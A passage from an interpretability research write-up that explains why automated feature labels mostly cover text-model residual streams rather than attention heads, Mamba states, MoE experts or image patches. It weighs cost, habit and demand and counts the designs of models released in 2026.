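|---|---|---|---|
| No single activation per input | Principle | Attention heads, recurrent states, whole experts | Vision features, Mamba's residual stream |
| Cost | Money | Vision features, methods that use agents, the largest models | Mamba-130m, attention heads |
| Prompts that suit prose | Mostly habit | Code, specialised images, DNA | Everyday photographs, most MoE features |
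| Software and hosting | Habit and money | Vision encoders, Mamba until recently | MoE models and recent hybrids |
| Demand | Habit | Less popular models of any kind | Attention heads and image patches in popular models |

DNA is the main exception to the "mostly habit" label.

Most of these reasons don't apply to Mamba's residual stream. Its features have one activation per token, their exemplars are ordinary text, and describing all of them would cost about $510. Software support was once a problem, but TransformerLens now has an adapter. Low demand is therefore the most likely explanation, though a shortage of good dictionaries, which led Nagaraj and colleagues to train their own, may also contribute.

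The same reasoning applies to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which already has dictionaries for every layer. A user could describe the features in one dictionary for less than the price of a textbook, plus the cost of running the model. Neuronpedia's labels for gpt-oss-20b show that an MoE architecture doesn't prevent labelling.

The lack of labels for attention heads is harder to explain by low demand or high cost. Neuronpedia has put dashboards for 36,000 heads online, which suggests that people want to study them. The best explanation is still that it is difficult to choose one number for each head, or one sentence that describes all of its behaviours.

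### Does the imbalance matter?

The imbalance is arguably a sensible priority. Language models are widely used, and a description is more useful when many researchers study the same model, because they can check and correct one another's work. Text is also a good place to develop methods before applying them elsewhere. For example, Microsoft's study of visual concepts adapted EleutherAI's detection test to images. A residual-stream dictionary also works in much the same way for MoE and hybrid models, so labelling the stream first gives some coverage of all of them.

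The main reply is that the typical open model is no longer a plain text transformer. Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, catalogues new open models and their designs. The copy from late November 2026 has 93 entries dated that year:

| Design | Entries |
|---|---|
| MoE, including MoE hybrids | 71 |
| Hybrid without MoE | 8 |
| Neither MoE nor hybrid | 14 |

Of the 28 hybrid models, 20 are also MoE models. Fourteen models are neither, and five of those accept images or other media as well as text. The remaining nine, about a tenth of the entries, resemble the models for which researchers developed most of these tools.

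These are counts of releases, so they don't show that most people use MoE or multimodal models. Raschka chose the entries, a gallery of architectures may favour unusual designs, and several entries are new versions of the same model. Still, the counts make it hard to treat MoE and multimodal models as a niche.

Labelling has begun to cover models other than text-only transformers. Of the 14 dictionaries in the June table, three are for Gemma 4 and five are for Qwen3.5. Both models accept images, and Qwen3.5 also has recurrent layers. But the labels are for residual-stream features, so they don't show which recurrent layer or expert produced a feature.

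How much this matters depends on what someone wants to know. A label for the residual stream may be enough to tell whether a hybrid model represents a legal concept at a certain token, but probably not whether the recurrent state still holds a name from 5,000 tokens earlier. The gap is easier to defend for vision-only encoders than for image patches in models like Gemma 4. Someone who studies DINO knows they must produce their own descriptions, whereas someone who gives Gemma 4 a photograph can look up a label without realising that it may have come only from text.

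Starting to close this last gap would be fairly cheap. The labelled dictionary for Gemma 4 E4B has about 65,000 features. Describing all of them from image patches, at 4.7 cents each, would cost about $3,100, or less if many are never active on images. Any gaps in the dictionary itself would remain.
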